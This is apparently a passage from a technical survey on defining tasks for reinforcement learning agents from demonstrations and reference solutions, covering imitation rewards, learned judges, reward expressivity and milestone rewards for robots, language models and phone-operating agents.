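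The random-goal runs defined where the robot should end up, but on the two box-mounting skills the robot never learned to get there without imitation. Imitation alone worked from familiar starting positions and much less well elsewhere. These results are as expected if the goal specifies the task and imitation guides learning, except that the clip again also affected how the robot moved. The policy trained with hand-written rewards and no clip often finished in about two seconds what took the human about ten, and it jumped down from a half-metre-high box.

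### Reward bias and goal proximity

Adversarial imitation seems less rigid than tracking because it doesn't require the agent to match the reference at set times. But its rewards can favour a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the demonstrations.

Let D be the probability, according to the classifier, that a state came from the demonstrator. One common formula for turning D into a reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both rewards increase as the agent looks more like the demonstrator, but they are not interchangeable if the agent can affect how long a run lasts.

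Suppose an agent imitates so well that the classifier can only guess, with D = 0.5 at every step, and finishes the task in ten steps. The always-positive formula gives it a reward of about 0.69 per step, for a total of 6.9. An agent that loiters in states with D = 0.1 gets only about 0.105 per step, but its total overtakes the successful agent's after 66 steps. Retraining the classifier can lower the reward for loitering but can't make it negative. The always-negative formula can instead favor ending early. The ten-step success now totals -6.9, while an agent that ends its run on the first step, say by falling over in a state with D = 0.1, gets -2.3. Kostrikov and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called reward bias, in 2018. The value rule had a similar fault.

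In 2021, Lee, Szot and colleagues, in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, combined adversarial imitation with a progress reward. They trained a network on the states of successful demonstrations to predict

f(sₜ) = 0.95^(T − t),

where T is the length of the demonstration. The value is 1 at the goal, 0.95 one step before it and about 0.6 ten steps before it. The network also learned to output 0 for every state the agent visited, which kept it from giving high values to unfamiliar states. The agent's reward was the rise in f from one state to the next, minus a penalty in states where five such networks disagreed.

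The adversarial part of the method trains the network to output 0 for the agent's states, as if the agent had failed, even when its runs succeed. Lee and colleagues point out that once the agent behaves like the demonstrator, the ideal network outputs the average of the two labels, which is half the intended value. The values stay in the same order because all of them are halved.

Learning how far along a state is appears to carry over to new situations better than learning to tell the demonstrator's states from the agent's, which suggests that this reward differs from distribution matching. Lee and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, with demonstrations from only a quarter of the possible starting and goal positions. Their agent reached nearly all goals after two million steps, while adversarial methods that also used only states failed to learn the task. Behaviour cloning, which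 also had the demonstrator's actions, reached about 60% of goals, and adversarial imitation with actions reached about 30%. However, both methods with access to actions did better than Lee and colleagues' agent on a task where a simulated four-legged robot walks to a flag.

Lee and colleagues also compared two of the reward rules from the letter example. Averaged over four tasks, using the rise in f as the reward improved success by about 67% over an adversarial method that used single states, while using f itself at every step improved it by about 26%. Neither figure includes the penalty for disagreement. Using f itself worked better for the four-legged robot, apparently because a reward that is always positive encouraged it to stay on its feet longer.

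A negative reward bias helped on another task, in which a robot hand had to turn a block. Rewarding the rise in f worked poorly, even with a small penalty per step, while a plain adversarial method did well. Lee and colleagues explain that the adversarial method's rewards were strongly negative, which pushed the agent to end the run as soon as possible, and that the run could end early only if the block reached the target angle. When they put f into the same adversarial formula, their agent beat the plain adversarial method. The environment's check for success had affected the agent through the length of the run. An experiment can thus leave out the success reward and still let a verifiable outcome help define the task.

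RARM's confidence gate, like the penalty for disagreement, deals with the risk that an agent will seek out states where the progress estimate is too high.

### Similarity to an expert's steps

For a language model solving a mathematics problem, a reference trajectory is a worked solution. The state is the text so far, and an action can be the next step of the argument. Behaviour cloning fine-tunes the model to reproduce the solution word by word.

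Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, replace fine-tuning with a similarity reward. They took a set of 1,000 hard problems with solutions in numbered steps, written by the model DeepSeek R1, and set aside 60 problems for validation. In each training example, the model sees the problem and the expert's steps up to some point. It reasons privately, in whatever way it likes, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

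R = 2M / T,

where M is the amount of matching text between its step and the expert's, and T is the combined length of the two. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

This reward measures how closely the model's step resembles the expert's, so a step can score well without making progress. Suppose the expert's step is "x = 5" and similarity is the fraction of characters that match. The wrong step "x = 6" matches four of the five characters and scores 0.8, while the correct step "5 = x" matches only the middle three and scores 0.6. The reward is highest when the model reproduces the expert's exact words. Every example also starts from the expert's own earlier steps, so the model gets no practice at continuing from its mistakes. The method is close to behaviour cloning in what it requires and in its optimum, although it leaves the model's private reasoning unconstrained and gives partial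 credit.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition and university-level problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Reward for correct final answers | 24.5% |
| Similarity to the whole solution at once | 25.9% |
| Similarity step by step | 27.6% |
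| Step by step, then correct final answers | 28.3% |

A reward whose optimum is a copy of the expert led to better problem-solving than direct copying did. Deng and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on the 60 validation problems, so the similarity reward alone didn't determine the final model. The experiment didn't test what would happen if training fully maximized this reward, which scores "x = 6" higher than "5 = x".

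Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, training on 5,000 expert trajectories split into 134,000 single steps. When told which files to edit, the trained model fixed 14.8% of a standard set of real software problems, against 5.8% for the model it started from and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, a version fine-tuned by another group. SWE-Gym-7B was trained on different trajectories, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Deng and colleagues say the method needs expert solutions that divide cleanly into steps and a model that can already produce sensible attempts.

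### Hiding the reference from the policy

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) moves further from copying. The policy never sees the reference solution. It attempts the problem from scratch, and a judge that can see the reference scores the attempt from 1 to 5. The system rescales this score to between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the judge was a copy of the same model, instructed to verify the attempt and not to repair it. The model had failed every problem in all of 64 attempts, so a reward for correct answers alone would rarely have given it a signal to learn from.

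One version of the method, ExpRL-Outcome, scores the whole response and compares it with other responses to the same problem. The other, ExpRL-Process, divides the response into segments and gives the response a score at the end of each, s₁ to s_T. Every segment then receives an advantage, a number that makes its text more likely in future if positive and less likely if negative:

A₁ = s₁ − s_T, and Aₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁ for every later segment.

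The later advantages are signed differences that add up to s_T − s₁. The first advantage is s₁ − s_T, so the total is always zero.

Take a response with scores 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The advantages are −0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.5. Training makes the second and fourth segments more likely and the first less likely, although the first was the opening of a successful solution. The method credits improvement within a response and gives no credit to the response as a whole. A response that scores 1 throughout gets zero for every segment, as does one that scores 0 throughout, and so does any response with only one segment. A segment also gets no credit for later advances that it makes possible. (A total of zero doesn't mean that nothing changes. Each segment's advantage applies to all the text in it, so longer segments have more influence.)

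Xiang and colleagues describe the judge as scoring everything written so far, but the prompt they publish asks it to score a single step. If it scored steps individually, a run of equally good steps would earn nothing after the first. After training with ExpRL-Process, many responses also had only one segment or were not divided at all, which left the method with no progress between segments to reward. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the zero reward they gave overlong responses, since a related model trained without that limit kept dividing its responses.

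They compared ExpRL with three other ways of using the same problems: fine-tuning on the reference solutions, a sparse reward for correct final answers, and self-distillation. In self-distillation, a copy of the model sees the reference, and the model learns to match that copy's word probabilities on its own attempts. Every model then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning, without the references and with reward only for correct final answers. The table gives plain averages of single-attempt accuracy over four sets of competition problems.

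| First stage | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.5% | – |
| Fine-tuning on references | 4.8% | 24.7% |
| Sparse reward | 44.0% | 48.2% |
| Self-distillation | 41.8% | 48.8% |
| ExpRL-Outcome | 46.4% | 51.9% |
| ExpRL-Process | 46.6% | 51.3% |

Fine-tuning, self-distillation and ExpRL all used the same reference solutions, but their results ranged from a collapse to the best scores in the table. So even if the reference supplied all the information, the results would still depend heavily on whether the model copied the reference or used it to assess its own work.

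Checked answers defined the task by the second stage, so the second-stage figures are evidence about guidance. Xiang and colleagues make the same point when they write that first-stage rewards need not be perfectly accurate. The first-stage figures are a closer test of whether the judge's score could define the task. They are encouraging but modest, and cover only 230 training steps with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

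ExpRL also keeps some incentive to retrace the reference solution. When scoring whole responses, the judge rates how likely the reasoning is to lead to the exact reference solution. When scoring steps, it accepts a different approach only if that approach supports the same necessary intermediate claims. A shorter proof that avoids those claims could lose credit, much as the mail slot does when the designer rewards each checkpoint.

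Another experiment by Xiang and colleagues bears on the sceptic's first premise. They gave judges a fixed set of responses along with the right reference, no reference, or a reference from a different problem. They averaged two error rates, the share of wrong answers scored 4 or 5 and the share of right answers scored 3 or less. A judge whose scores were unrelated to correctness would average 50%.

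| Judge and material | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6-billion-parameter judge, mathematics | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| 4-billion-parameter judge, mathematics | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| 4-billion-parameter judge, programming | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

In mathematics, the larger judge got most of its accuracy from the reference, but the smallest judge could not use the same reference at all. In programming, the reference made almost no difference, and the judge seems to have predicted from the code whether it would run correctly. The first premise is therefore roughly true for some tasks but not others, and even where the reference matters most, it helps only a judge that is able to use it.

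Programming was also where ExpRL did worst compared with other methods. With a larger, 8-billion-parameter policy, first-stage training with ExpRL-Outcome raised accuracy on programming problems from 36.5% to 41.9%, but a sparse reward based on running the code raised it to 55.0%. Xiang and colleagues recommend using such a check directly where one exists.

### Earning the reward without matching the demonstrator

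These experiments do not show whether a learner can do as well as a demonstrator without coming to resemble it. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that it can, under stated assumptions. They consider questions with many acceptable answers, such as mathematics problems whose solutions can be written up in many ways. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and never receives a reward. It must answer new questions correctly nearly as often as the demonstrator would, but it may give quite different answers.

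The usual way to learn from demonstrations is to choose the policy that makes them most likely, as fine-tuning does. Joshi and colleagues show that this works if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set. That assumption is strong because it requires modelling how a particular person picks among correct answers, down to wording and punctuation. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a small known set, and that the demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way.

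Under this weaker assumption, maximising likelihood can fail even when there are only two possible answers, 0 and 1. Suppose there are two candidate rules: the true one accepts only 0, and the other accepts both answers. Every demonstration then shows 0, which is consistent with both rules. A maximum-likelihood policy can therefore follow the second rule and answer 1 on a question it hasn't seen, and more demonstrations won't rule this out.

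The alternative that Joshi and colleagues propose gives each candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For each question, the learner gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. It then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator and updates the weights as follows:

- If a rule rejects the demonstrator's answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If a rule accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.
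- If a rule accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.

In the example with two rules, the answer 0 has a weight of 2 and the answer 1 has a weight of 1, so the learner answers 0 from the start.

This works in general because the total weight never rises above its starting value, the number of rules N. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so doubling never adds more weight than is removed. The true rule never loses weight, and its weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After k mistakes its weight is 2ᵏ, which can't exceed N, so k is at most log₂ N. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces and however many correct answers each one has, even though it is never told which of its answers were mistakes.

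The guarantee requires a set of candidate rules that includes the true one, and the demonstrations don't provide that set. It also ensures only that the learner's success rate will be close to the demonstrator's. Within those limits, the learner doesn't have to identify the task. In the example with two rules, it can answer every question correctly without learning whether 1 would also have been acceptable.

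## Whether visiting reference states can define a goal

Joshi and colleagues' learner doesn't have to identify the task, but the letter robot's designer has to decide what earns reward. She has no sensor for success, so her obvious option is to compare the robot's state with the states in the recording. She could require the robot to reach the last reference state, to visit all of them in order, or to visit each as often as the demonstrator did. Ordinary behaviour can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

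| What the robot does | Reaches the last reference state | Visits all in order | Visits each as often as the demonstrator | Designer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the recording | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeats it, but waits an hour at the cabinet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses the mail slot | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Repeats the recording, then takes the letter out again | Yes | Yes | No | No |

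Matching frequencies, as adversarial imitation does, gives the right answer in the last row, but only because it rejects nearly every departure from the recording. Requiring every state in order rules out the mail slot. Requiring only the last state gives the wrong answer in just the last row, so it is the best candidate for defining the goal.

### The argument in four premises

To define the goal as reaching a state that matches r4, the designer has to assume four things:

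1. The reference succeeded.
2. The features that the system compares are the ones that made it a success.
3. Being in such a state is enough, whatever came before and whatever comes after.
4. Every acceptable outcome resembles some reference state.

If the first three premises are true, a robot that reaches a matching state has accomplished the goal. If the fourth is also true, reaching a matching state is the only way to accomplish the goal, so the two are equivalent. The reasoning is valid, but each premise can easily be false.

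If two identical envelopes lie on the desk and the robot locks away the wrong one, the last camera image still shows a closed drawer, just as in the recording. The recording was a success only if the right letter was in the drawer, and the image doesn't show which letter is there, so the second premise is false.

A drawer that only looks locked causes the same problem, because a camera can't see the bolt. The robot earns its full reward by closing the drawer, and with discounting it earns more that way than by also turning the key. The bolt may also have missed in the recording. In that case the first premise is false, and a more exact comparison wouldn't help, because the robot would still be rewarded for leaving the drawer unlocked.

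The third premise fails if the robot locks the drawer and opens it again a minute later. The designer can prevent this during training by ending each run at the first match, but she still hasn't decided whether the letter must stay locked up for a minute or a year.

If the robot breaks a vase on the way, that can be evidence against either of two premises. If the pieces are still on the floor at the end, the final state differs from the recorded one, and the comparison left out a feature that mattered. If someone has swept them up and put out an identical vase, only the past differs, and the third premise is wrong.

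Finally, there may be a fireproof cabinet beside the one in the recording. The designer would prefer to find the letter there, but the robot gets no reward for using it, because the fourth premise is false.

This last kind of failure does the least harm. The robot misses a better outcome, but the one it achieves is acceptable, at least until the cabinet in the recording jams. When one of the other premises is false, some failures match the last reference state, and training favours those failures whenever they are easier than the real task.

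### How many goals fit a recording

The second premise requires the designer to know which features made the recording a success. Suppose that n true-or-false features describe the office at the end of a run, such as whether the letter is in the drawer, the drawer is locked, the vase is intact or the lights are on. Suppose also that the goal requires particular values for some features and leaves the others free. After one success, each feature could be either free or required to have its recorded value, so 2ⁿ goals fit the recording.

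With ten features, there are 1,024 possible goals. If a second success differs from the first in k features, none of those k is required, and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ goals remain. For example, if the lights, the blinds and the position of a chair differ, 128 of the 1,024 goals remain.

More recordings help identify the goal only if they vary in ways the earlier ones didn't. If a vase is intact in every recording, we can't tell whether the demonstrator was taking care of it. A success can also only rule out possible requirements, so a goal with no requirements, which every state satisfies, is consistent with any number of successes.

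Failures can show which features the goal requires. If a failed run's final state differs from a successful one only in the lock, the lock must be required, which eliminates half of the 128 possible goals. A failure that differs in three of the seven remaining features shows only that at least one of the three matters, which eliminates just 16 goals. Near misses are therefore the most useful data, but a designer who records only successes never collects them.

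She could require every feature that all her recordings share. If her list of features contains the ones that matter, this test will reject every failure, but it will also reject many successes. If the shared features include the date on the wall calendar, the robot may be unable to pass at all.

The count also makes the recordings seem more informative than they are, because it assumes that the goal is a list of requirements. "In this cabinet or the fireproof one" doesn't have that form. Ten features allow 1,024 different states, and if any set of states could be the goal, one success leaves 2¹⁰²³ possibilities. Each new success state only halves that number. Without some assumption about what goals look like, the designer learns from a success only that the state it shows satisfies the goal.

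### Tasks that no reward on states can express

Even a designer who knows exactly what she wants may be unable to express it as a reward for being in certain states. A match with r4 is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the current step and not on anything earlier. Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask which tasks such rewards can express, and they consider three notions of a task:

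- A set of acceptable policies. The reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. (In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different returns, as long as each earns more than any unacceptable one.)
- An ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. One example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

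For each notion, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. In one of their examples, the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose a robot passes door A and then door B, and must lock exactly one of them. Its state records only its location. Let the reward be a₁ for locking A and a₀ for leaving it open, and b₁ and b₀ for the same choices at B.

| Policy | Return | Acceptable |
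|---|---|---|
| Lock only A | a₁ + b₀ | Yes |
| Lock only B | a₀ + b₁ | Yes |
| Lock both | a₁ + b₁ | No |
| Lock neither | a₀ + b₀ | No |

The two acceptable returns add up to a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't each earn more than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting the second door doesn't change this, since it only rescales b₀ and b₁.

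Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. A smaller share had one when the acceptable policies were less alike, as they may be in tasks with several good routes. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

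Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, observe that if a task is defined as a single desired policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They think this standard is too weak, because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. They show that no Markov reward meets this stricter standard for most multi-objective, risk-sensitive, and modal tasks.

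The first kind combines several objectives. A single reward can reproduce the designer's ranking only if she would accept a weighted sum of them. She can't use one to express a strict priority, such as protecting the vase first and comparing speed only between equally safe policies.

The second kind involves caution. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such a person with a curved utility function, under which 11 is less than twice as good as 5. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no second Markov reward can curve the returns of the first in this way for all possible trajectories. Any Markov reward that ranks the trajectories in the same order has returns that differ from the originals only by a shift and a change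 of scale.

Tasks of the third kind depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". In the letter example, the designer may want the letter locked away but still retrievable. If the robot locks the drawer and drops the key down a drain, the letter is retrievable only if the caretaker has a spare key. If the designer knows an environment completely, some reward can specify the task there. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the condition on what the agent could do makes no difference to the task.

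A reward can express a plain goal without running into these limits. If the state shows whether the letter is locked in the cabinet, the designer can reward reaching a state where it is, and the remaining difficulty is detecting that state. The limits apply once the designer also cares about how the robot got there, what it risked or what it made impossible.

### Adding history to the state

Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. A designer can still add selected facts about the past to the state. For the robot that must lock exactly one door, the designer only needs to add whether it locked A, so that its reward at B can depend on that. But including history fixes only some of the failures described so far.

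| Failure | Does history repair it? |
|---|---|
| Look-alike letter | Yes, if a camera followed the right letter all the way into the drawer |
| Drawer that only looks locked | Only if something in the run gives it away, such as a tug on the handle |
| Drawer reopened later | No, the designer has to check later |
| Broken vase, since replaced | Yes, with a record of the breakage |
| Better cabinet never shown | No |
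| Locking exactly one of two doors | Yes |
| Caution about gambles | Yes, in runs of limited length, with a record of the time and the reward so far |
| Strict priority between two averages | No, since the averages are over many runs and one run's history doesn't contain them |
| Keeping the letter retrievable | No, this depends on what else could happen |

Adding history to the state also makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy. If the state includes the whole past, a robot that used the mail slot is in a different state from one that walked to the cabinet, even though the letter and the drawer are the same. The robot can then match the last reference state only by retracing the recording. To avoid this, the designer has to add only the facts about the past that matter, which again requires knowing what made the reference a success.

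### Checkpoints from a video of a game

Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, ran one of the clearest experiments on rewarding reference states alone. They trained agents on three Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, in which points are so sparse that an agent acting at random hardly ever scores. In the main test, the agents never received the game's score as a reward.

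The reference for each game was one YouTube video of a person playing. Such videos differ from the game's own output in colour, size and shape, so comparing pixels works badly. Aytar and colleagues instead trained a network on three videos of each game to predict the time between two frames, and between a frame and a snippet of sound. To do this well, the network has to detect whatever changes as play proceeds. Parts of it came to respond to the player, the enemies and the list of items carried. Including the sound made it respond more to important objects such as keys, probably because collecting one makes a distinctive noise.

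They then placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame of the chosen video, about one per second. The agent received a reward of 0.5 when the network's description of the agent's screen was similar enough to its description of the next checkpoint or the one after. The agent could therefore skip a checkpoint now and then but not take a long shortcut.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
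|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method with demonstrations (DQfD) | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human player | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Checkpoints only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoints and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
| People in the collected videos | 6,100 to 242,900 | 27,334 to 114,000 | 101,500 to 101,800 |

The same learning algorithm scored nothing in the first two games without checkpoints, and with checkpoints based on raw pixels it made progress only in Private Eye. The second premise therefore mattered a lot in practice, since the same video was nearly useless until the comparison used suitable features.

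The agents trained on checkpoints alone scored far above the average human, so a reference can replace a reward that the designer withholds. But the checkpoints specified the route of the person in the video, which led to points because that person was trying to score. A video of someone touring the rooms and collecting nothing would have given equally good checkpoints but a poor score. The designer conveyed what counts as playing well by choosing the video.

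Adding the game's score to the reward raised results by 56% in Montezuma's Revenge and 40% in Pitfall!. The extra reward may have made some stretches easier to learn, or it may have favoured behaviour that the checkpoints didn't. In Private Eye it made almost no difference, and both agents came within about 4% of the people in the videos, all of whom had nearly the same score. Following a good route seems to be most of what that game requires. (These figures are for the best policy in each game. If Aytar and colleagues picked it by score, the score had some influence even on the agents that never received it.)

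### Reference states as successive goals

*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cago, a method that uses the states of a demonstration as a series of goals instead of rewarding the agent for each one it visits. Cago counts how often the agent has come close to each state and finds the furthest one it has reached often enough, for example a hundred times. The next goal is a random state within about a tenth of the demonstration's length on either side of that point. Once the agent has reached the goal or run out of time, a second policy, trained by behaviour cloning, takes over and explores further.

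The agent trains in a learned simulation of its environment, where its reward is minus the estimated number of steps to the current goal. This reward includes no separate check that the task is done. Duan and colleagues tested Cago on eleven simulated robot tasks with only 10 or 20 demonstrations each. On the five hardest tasks in MetaWorld, a standard set, it learned faster and reached higher final success rates than the comparison methods. On three tasks from another set, ManiSkill, no other method reached a high success rate.

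On three of the tasks, a version that always aimed at the last state of the demonstration performed considerably worse, even though the definition of the goal was the same. Here the intermediate states only guided the agent, and the last state defined the task.

In a new situation there is no demonstration to supply that last state, so a network predicts it from the agent's current observation. Duan and colleagues train the network to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the demonstration's true final state. This works if similar starts lead to similar endings. If half the demonstrators had put the letter in one cabinet and half in another, the prediction with the smallest average error would lie halfway between the two, in a state where nobody has ever succeeded. The fourth premise requires every acceptable outcome to resemble some reference state, and a designer who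 meets it by recording several outcomes must avoid averaging them together.

### Learning from examples of success

If the final state defines the goal, the designer may not need a trajectory. She could photograph several offices in which the letter is safely locked away. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh et al., 2018) introduced a method of this kind, called VICE, which uses samples of desired states instead of full demonstrations. The agent tries to maximise the probability that an event, such as the task being done, happens at some point in the future.

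As in adversarial imitation, a classifier and a policy train in turn, but here the classifier learns to tell the robot's states from the success examples. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to success. Unlike a fixed classifier, this one can learn to reject a state it mistakes for success, because once the robot finds that state, it soon appears among the negative examples. But the classifier can't learn a difference that its input doesn't show, such as whether a drawer is locked or merely closed when the two photographs are identical.

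Once the robot improves, the negative examples also include real successes, as they did for Lee and colleagues' progress network. The classifier also learns whatever separates the designer's examples from the robot's recent behaviour, which may be irrelevant to the goal. If the designer took all her photographs at noon and the robot practises at night, the classifier can easily tell them apart by the light.

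*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) notes that the original method needs each success example to include an action as well as a state, which is an odd thing to ask of a user. Its version removes this requirement and adds active queries, in which a person labels some of the states the robot reaches. These labels can supply the near misses that a collection of successes lacks. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds VICE into a system in which robots practise without anyone resetting the scene between attempts and the user provides only images of the finished task.

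Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, train a classifier to predict future success directly. Its target is 1 for a success example. For any other state, the target is

y = γw / (1 + γw),

where w is the classifier's odds of success at the next step, its output divided by one minus its output. The odds that correspond to y are exactly γw, so each step away from success multiplies the odds by γ. If γ is 0.9 and the next step has odds of 1, the target is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, which corresponds to odds of 0.9. One step earlier the odds are 0.81. The policy learns to choose actions for which the classifier's output is high.

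The result resembles Lee and colleagues' measure of goal proximity, which required the order of the states in successful runs. Eysenbach and colleagues need only examples of the end states and get the rest from the agent's own experience. Their method doesn't reward a robot for following the recorded route to the mail slot, so it avoids the main fault of checkpoints. It still depends on the four premises. In particular, VICE's event only has to happen at some point, so a run can count as a success even if the robot locks the drawer and later reopens it.

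### Milestones for software agents

Alternative routes are a practical issue for software agents that operate phones and websites, because an app usually offers several ways to reach the same result. A program can often check the result afterwards, but success may come only after twenty or more taps, so researchers add rewards for milestones along the way.

*PROGRM* (2025) extracts the milestones from successful runs. It groups runs that share most of their actions, finds the longest sequence of actions common to all runs in a group, allowing for other actions in between, and uses that sequence as a recipe. A run that has matched the first four actions of an eight-action recipe gets a progress label of 0.5. A language model learns to predict these labels, and the agent's reward is the change in predicted progress. A task can have several recipes, one per group, and the system labels each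 run using the recipe it completes most fully. A new route gets full credit only after enough successful runs have taken it to form a separate recipe.

However, an action that all successes share may not be necessary. If every recorded user happens to close the same pop-up window, closing it becomes a required step. The WikiHow benchmark, a set of tasks in an app of how-to articles, already has its own milestones, which made it possible to measure the error this causes. The agents attempted 150 test tasks.

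| Source of the reward | Tasks completed | Failures scored as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no reward | 56.0% | – |
| Model that predicts final success | 58.7% | 22.0% of all runs |
| Progress model, milestones from recipes | 59.3% | 7.3% of all runs |
| Progress model, benchmark's own milestones | 62.0% | 1.3% of all runs |

The recipes produced two thirds fewer false positives than the model that predicted only final success, but the number of completed tasks differed by only one out of 150. The benchmark's hand-specified milestones did better on both measures.

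In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) have a language model summarise a successful run as a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". Their system, ADMIRE, compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list, and the agent can't skip ahead. When the agent finds a better route, the language model revises the list. For example, if the agent learns to search instead of scrolling, searching becomes a milestone.

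On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 32.8% of the tasks before training, 39.7% after training on checked outcomes alone, and 44.0% after training with ADMIRE. Training with fixed milestones written by people gave 41.4%. On a second benchmark, the fixed milestones did better, with 63.0% against ADMIRE's 61.1%. Averaged over both benchmarks, revising the milestones gave this model an advantage of only 0.4 points over keeping them fixed.

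Hao, Hao and colleagues (2026) object in *StainFlow* that a single list of milestones treats one route as the task. An agent that reaches the same result another way, such as through a search, a share menu or a list of recent items, misses credit for real progress or gets credit for milestones that don't matter on its route. ADMIRE can add a new route to its list only after a run by that route has succeeded, and the list still describes one route at a time.

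StainFlow tracks the items an instruction mentions, such as a contact or a file, instead of steps. A model that can read screenshots lists these items and estimates at each step how clearly each one is visible. The estimate fades while the item is out of sight. When an estimate is high or changes, the step becomes a candidate for progress, and the model examines it together with other steps that involve the same items, however far apart those steps are. The reward gives visibility a weight of 0.4 and confirmed progress a weight of 0.6.

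Hao and colleagues trained a newer 8-billion-parameter model on AndroidWorld under several rewards. OS-Themis, another milestone system, repeatedly revises its milestones, which takes more compute. For the last three rows, the same 27-billion-parameter model assessed the runs.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Checked outcome only | 54.3% |
| ADMIRE | 57.8% |
| OS-Themis | 60.3% |
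| StainFlow | 62.3% |

These results fit the objection but don't establish it, because StainFlow differs from the other systems in more than its tolerance of new routes. In a test with a smaller assessing model, Hao and colleagues kept the tracking of items but let the model examine only the steps next to each candidate. Success fell from 60.3% to 57.8%, below OS-Themis's 58.6% with the same assessing model and barely above ADMIRE's 56.9%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from better evidence about each step. When they rewarded visibility alone, failed runs still earned 0.62 per step on average, against 0.85 for successful ones, so having the right things on the screen is a poor sign that the task was done.

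Milestone systems give no reward for a step that hits no milestone, so a run of twenty steps that hits all seven of its milestones averages only 0.35 per step. Hao and colleagues also take the low average reward of successful runs, at most 0.38 per step, as a sign that milestones miss progress, but an average that low can occur even when a run hits every milestone.

ADMIRE and StainFlow both keep the checked outcome in the training reward, and ADMIRE also needs it to identify the successful runs from which it draws its milestones. Zheng and colleagues use milestones only as an auxiliary reward and say that replacing the outcome check with them remains unexplored. StainFlow can also judge on its own whether a run is complete. On a separate collection of recorded runs, with the strongest model that Hao and colleagues tried, 87.5% of the runs it classified as complete were complete. If that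 judgement replaced the outcome check, about one in eight accepted runs would be a failure, even before any agent had been trained to satisfy it.

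## What a learned judge adds to a reference

A recording doesn't show which of its features matter, and most states the letter robot reaches will differ from the recorded ones in several ways at once. For example, the robot may fold the letter in half or leave the key in the lock. A learned judge is one way to decide which of these differences matter.

That decision is part of the specification, because the same recording can lead to different best policies under different judges. One judge checks where the letter is and whether the drawer is locked. It gives the mail slot full marks, and with discounting the robot does best by using it. Another judge compares whole camera images and takes marks off because the robot is standing at the desk instead of the cabinet. If it takes off more than 19%, then with a discount of 0.9 the four-move reference path earns more than the two-move shortcut.

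Two surveys of robot judges come close to this argument. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), how a judge learns to compare states with a goal determines which deviations affect its score. For instance, a judge that tracks particular objects can respond to a change that a comparison of whole images averages out. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that progress depends on history and isn't directly visible in an image, so a judge must determine which evidence is relevant.

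The instruction "lock the letter in the cabinet" states a goal that a learned judge can get wrong. A judge that gives full marks for an unlocked drawer, for example, contradicts the instruction. But the instruction doesn't cover the fold or the key, so a judge that scores them isn't measuring anything the designer has settled. Because training follows the judge's score rather than the instruction, a bad judge changes what the robot is trained to do, even if the designer's stated goal stays the same.

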